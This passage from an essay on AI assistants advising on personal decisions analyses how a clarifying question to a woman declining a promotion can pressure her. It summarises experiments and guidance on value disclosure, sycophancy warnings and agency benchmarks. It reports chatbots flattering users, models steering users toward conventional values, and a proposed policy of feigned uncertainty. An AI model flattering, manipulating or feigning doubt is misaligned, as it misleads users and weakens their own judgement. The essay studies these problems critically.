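The questions also made the recommendations more personal, which may explain some of these effects. Still, if the assistant explains why it is asking, the woman could feel less judged and then check the drafted refusal less carefully.

The explanation also has to be true. An assistant that questions refusals but never acceptances can't honestly say that it asks everyone. If it did ask everyone, people might dismiss the question as automatically as they click "OK" on a file-deletion prompt. That would reduce the pressure, but the question would also rarely make them think.

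*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a draft of instructions for AI models by the research group Forethought, similarly suggests that the assistant can present a bias as something that "anyone in your position might face" instead of accusing the user of it. This is kinder, but the choice of which bias to mention can still favour one side. If the assistant told the woman that anyone offered a promotion might be afraid of the responsibility, she would conclude that it thinks she is afraid.

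### Disclosing a leaning

People take a doubt more seriously when its source seems unbiased. If the assistant said "I tend to give careers a lot of weight", the woman could discount its doubt the way she discounts her manager's.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 149 people from India and the United States. Each person wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences. One group saw nothing about the AI's values. A second saw charts of those values before writing, including how the AI ranked family, work and religion. A third answered the survey questions the AI had answered before seeing the charts, and a fourth saw their own answers next to the AI's.

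On average, the AI's share of the finished text was 20% lower in the three groups that saw its values than in the group that didn't. Only the second group differed significantly from the baseline: the AI contributed 24% of the text, compared with 36% in the baseline. This result is less certain than it looks because the test counted each person's two texts as separate observations. Letting people compare their values with the AI's had no detectable extra benefit.

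The researchers made the charts from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions, and later found that most of its writing suggestions were neutral on those values. So people may have relied on the AI less because they believed it had values, even though its suggestions seldom expressed them. People in the second group also included more personal details, such as family recipes and holiday traditions, though requests for leave stayed vague in every group.

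This suggests that the disclosure helped most when people could write about their own experiences, as the woman can about her choir. But using more of their own words is different from standing by a decision that an AI seems to doubt.

#### Warnings about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosures in an experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Everyone except a control group saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version stated only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

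Telling people in a banner that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on their answers. The table shows how the other two banners changed people's answers compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
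| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI but don't reliably reduce its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection. They suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the warnings didn't change that feeling.

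The contrast is less sharp than the title implies. People's belief that they were right fell nearly as much as perceived objectivity did, and the researchers could not rule out a fall of up to 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 they had chosen before the experiment as the smallest effect worth caring about. The labels may also have had a small effect on influence, though there is no sign of a large one.

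The warnings about ChatGPT's political bias had a clearer effect, possibly because they described a bias against the reader, while the flattery labels described one in the reader's favour. People are probably quicker to discount a source that is biased against them. An assistant that admitted to favouring careers would be warning the woman of a bias against her choice, so she might take the warning seriously.

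However, an assistant can only disclose a leaning that someone has identified, and Gao and colleagues note that models express different values in different situations. Disclosure may also reveal an opinion that the woman could previously only guess at. "I lean towards the promotion" might put more pressure on her than the original question did, though she could at least ask why and reject a bad answer.

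### Giving the considerations on both sides

An assistant that sets out the case for each option gives the woman reasons to weigh, so she has less need to guess what it thinks. It could mention that she might miss the higher salary if she refuses and her evenings if she accepts. The original question mentions only regret about refusing.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues propose two ways to make models answer like this more often. They call a reply "oracular" if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script. If a user asks "Should I do a PhD?", an oracular reply would be a recommendation to do one, while a less oracular reply might provide facts about PhD programmes or help the user reflect.

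The first proposal is to tell the model what the user wants. Adding a note that the user wanted to work the matter out alone consistently made replies less oracular, and a note that the user wanted a fast answer made them more so. When models had to choose the goal themselves, on prompts that had originally received oracular replies, the commercial models chose a fast answer as the user's goal 47–58% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the smaller open models.

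The second proposal is to train the model on pairs of replies so that it favours the reply in each pair that leaves the judgement to the user. This worked about as well as the added notes.

With both methods, the least oracular models also got the lowest quality scores from an automated judge. The researchers then asked 198 people to choose between ordinary replies and replies from the retrained models. People chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them form their own interpretation. The second figure was not significantly different from chance. The researchers didn't test whether such replies change what users decide or how much they depend on AI.

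Some people say they want this kind of help. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, 22 leaned towards having an AI help them reach their own conclusions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support, and six leaned towards being told what to do.

A two-sided answer can still favour one side. The promotion might get five bullet points on salary, status, pension, training and prospects, while the choir gets one on enjoyment. A reader who counts the points will think the promotion wins. A balanced tone may also make the assistant seem more impartial than it is, which would give its later questions more force. Even the AI "thinking partners", which recommended nothing, briefly shifted people's priorities.

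### Saying that she can decline to answer

The assistant could add "You don't have to answer that." This should ease the part of the pressure that comes from the woman feeling that she owes an answer, because she could ignore the question without seeming rude or evasive.

The evidence for this is limited and indirect. Students skipped questions only with the AI interviewer, and the audit of the careers programme recommended accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. Neither study compared the same question with and without permission to decline.

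The woman can decline to answer, but she has already read the question and may still lie awake wondering why the assistant asked. Telling her "You don't have to answer" can also make an ordinary question sound sensitive, as it does when a doctor says it.

An assistant can show that answering its question is optional by doing the task without waiting for an answer. If a woman asks for help turning down a request, for example, the assistant can draft the refusal first and put its question underneath. She can then copy the draft and leave. She doesn't have to trust an assurance that she needn't answer, because she already has the draft.

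### When the assistant has a view

Some of these signals would be false if the assistant favoured one option. An AI can have a stable tendency, even if it is debatable whether it has opinions in the way people do. If developers put the woman's situation to an assistant 100 times and it recommended the promotion 90 times, it would mislead her by saying "I have no leaning either way".

It could still truthfully say that it doesn't know what she values most, or that its tendency may come from its training text rather than from any insight into her life. It could also keep its view to itself. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, makes a similar distinction. It treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, but allows Claude to decline to share an opinion while acknowledging that it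 has one.

A developer who made an assistant feign uncertainty about everything to protect people's independence would be manipulating users for their own good. This would be true even if the hedges helped, as they did in the medical experiment, where the researchers had placed them at random and people's answers still improved. The policy might also stop working, because once people noticed that the assistant hedged everything, they could no longer use its hedges to tell a real doubt from a routine one. And the woman might need to know that the assistant is quite sure about something, such as the date by which she must reply to the offer.

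### What published guidance asks for

Developers and researchers disagree about whether an assistant should answer personal questions. In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. Forethought's draft would have the assistant give a recommendation if the user asks for one and the assistant knows enough about the situation. OpenAI's approach relies more on questions, so it matters more whether users hear judgements in them.

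In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the new version's five values apply to the choir case. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

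These values could conflict. Telling the woman about a leaning might be more honest, but leaving it out might better protect her agency, since she could defer to it. Worked examples could show how to resolve such conflicts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He otherwise finds the new version of the spec much like the old one, which he considers solid.

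Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. This guidance fits statements better than questions. Claude could ask the woman whether she is sure without expressing any confidence, and she might still take the question as Claude's opinion.

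Forethought's draft, which its author calls "very tentative", gives the most guidance on raising an unwelcome point. Under its guidance, an assistant raising a consideration that doesn't address what the user asked should say so openly, for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately". The assistant shouldn't push, and should hold back if the user is likely to find the point preachy or irrelevant. The draft also proposes that, before questioning how a user has framed a decision, the assistant consider whether the user would be thankful for it, now or in hindsight.

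This test is too easy for the assistant to pass because it relies partly on hindsight. If the woman gave way and took the promotion, she might come to like her new life and thank the assistant for its question. Her gratitude would not show that the assistant had given her a good reason to change her mind.

#### What HumanAgencyBench measures

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. Each of its six parts has 500 simulated user messages. Another AI model scores each reply, starting at ten points and deducting points for specified faults. The table gives the average scores of 20 models that were current at the time.

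| Part of the test | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for important information that is missing | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepts a user's unusual value instead of steering them towards conventional benefits | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, even if the user wants the AI to make it | 38.7% |
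| Encourage Learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or take on a similar personal or professional role | 37.2% |

The part on value manipulation is most similar to the choir case. Its simulated users care about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and must choose between that and a benefit such as money. Anthropic's models scored lowest of any developer's on this part, averaging 23.3%, but highest on deferring important decisions, at 60.7%. So a model can be good at leaving decisions to people and still nudge them towards conventional choices.

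The scores need careful interpretation. Sturgeon and colleagues read the replies on unusual values themselves and found that the models generally accepted those values. The AI judge also agreed only moderately with human raters, and the models tested are now old.

The test grades what assistants write but doesn't measure how it affects people. Its first part gives points for asking about missing information and deducts points for generic questions, but it doesn't measure whether a question sounds like a judgement. An assistant could get a high score and still make the woman doubt her choice.

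### The cost of asking less

The assistant could avoid the problem by drafting the refusal without asking anything. That would probably be fine for the woman, who has thought about her decision. But as a general policy, it would produce an assistant that goes along with everything and causes the harms found in the 2025 experiments on sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that asking more questions could be one remedy for flattery, because an AI that interviews people about a conflict might help them reason about it instead of immediately taking their side. This is sensible when someone has described a quarrel and left out the other person's point of view, but less clearly useful when someone has made a considered choice about how to spend her evenings.

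A specific question can also catch a mistake while raising less self-doubt than a general one. Imagine that 1,000 people tell an assistant they are refusing a promotion, and 50 of them wrongly assume the firm will repeat the offer. "Are you sure you won't regret that?" might lead some of the 50 to discover their mistake, but it gives the other 950 the same reason to doubt themselves. "Do you know whether they'd offer it again?" would address the mistake more directly, and most of the others could answer it and move on.

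The assistant may also disagree with a user outright. Under Forethought's draft, it should say so, give its reason and move on, then help anyway if the request is harmless. This is better than using a question to hint at disagreement. If the assistant can't find a reason worth stating, it probably shouldn't unsettle someone who has already decided.

An assistant should ask when the answer would change what it does next, or when it has noticed something specific that the user may have missed. It can ask more freely when the user wants a challenge or is about to cause serious, irreversible harm. The woman's decision to turn down a promotion is hard to undo, but it is her own choice and she has given a good reason for it, so it doesn't justify asking more freely.

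### Three ways to rewrite the question

The simplest rewrite accepts her decision and asks only about the task:

"Here's a polite refusal. Would you like it to say that you'd be interested in a similar post later?"

Her answer changes the draft, so she doesn't need to look for a hidden purpose in the question. She can also ignore the question, because she already has a usable letter. But if she wrongly believes that the firm makes such offers every year, this version won't help her find out. She may also read the letter less carefully after answering a question about it, as the people choosing smart locks did with their recommendations.

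A second version raises a fact:

"I don't know whether your firm would offer you this post again. Would that make a difference to you? If not, I'll draft the refusal."

She learns from this what the assistant is unsure about and why it is asking, and she can answer with one word. If she hadn't thought about future offers, she now has a real reason to reconsider. But the assistant mentions only one fact, and that fact could favour accepting. A fairer assistant might also ask whether the new job would really take up all her evenings, but that could favour accepting too, and further questions would soon turn a polite reminder into an interrogation.

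The third version covers both kinds of regret:

"Some people miss the money after refusing a promotion, and some miss their evenings after accepting one. I can't tell which would matter more to you, and I may give careers too much weight. Would you like to talk it through, or have you decided?"

This version treats the two options evenly, admits uncertainty about her values, discloses a possible leaning and lets her say that the matter is closed. But it is much longer than the original, and so many qualifications might make her think the assistant is trying to break bad news. The remark about careers belongs there only if the developers have evidence of such a leaning, because otherwise the assistant would be confessing to a bias just to sound modest.

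The first version suits the woman best, because she has told the assistant what she decided and why. The second would be better if the assistant had seen a sign that she was counting on another offer. The third is for someone who is still choosing and wants help, but she never asked for help.
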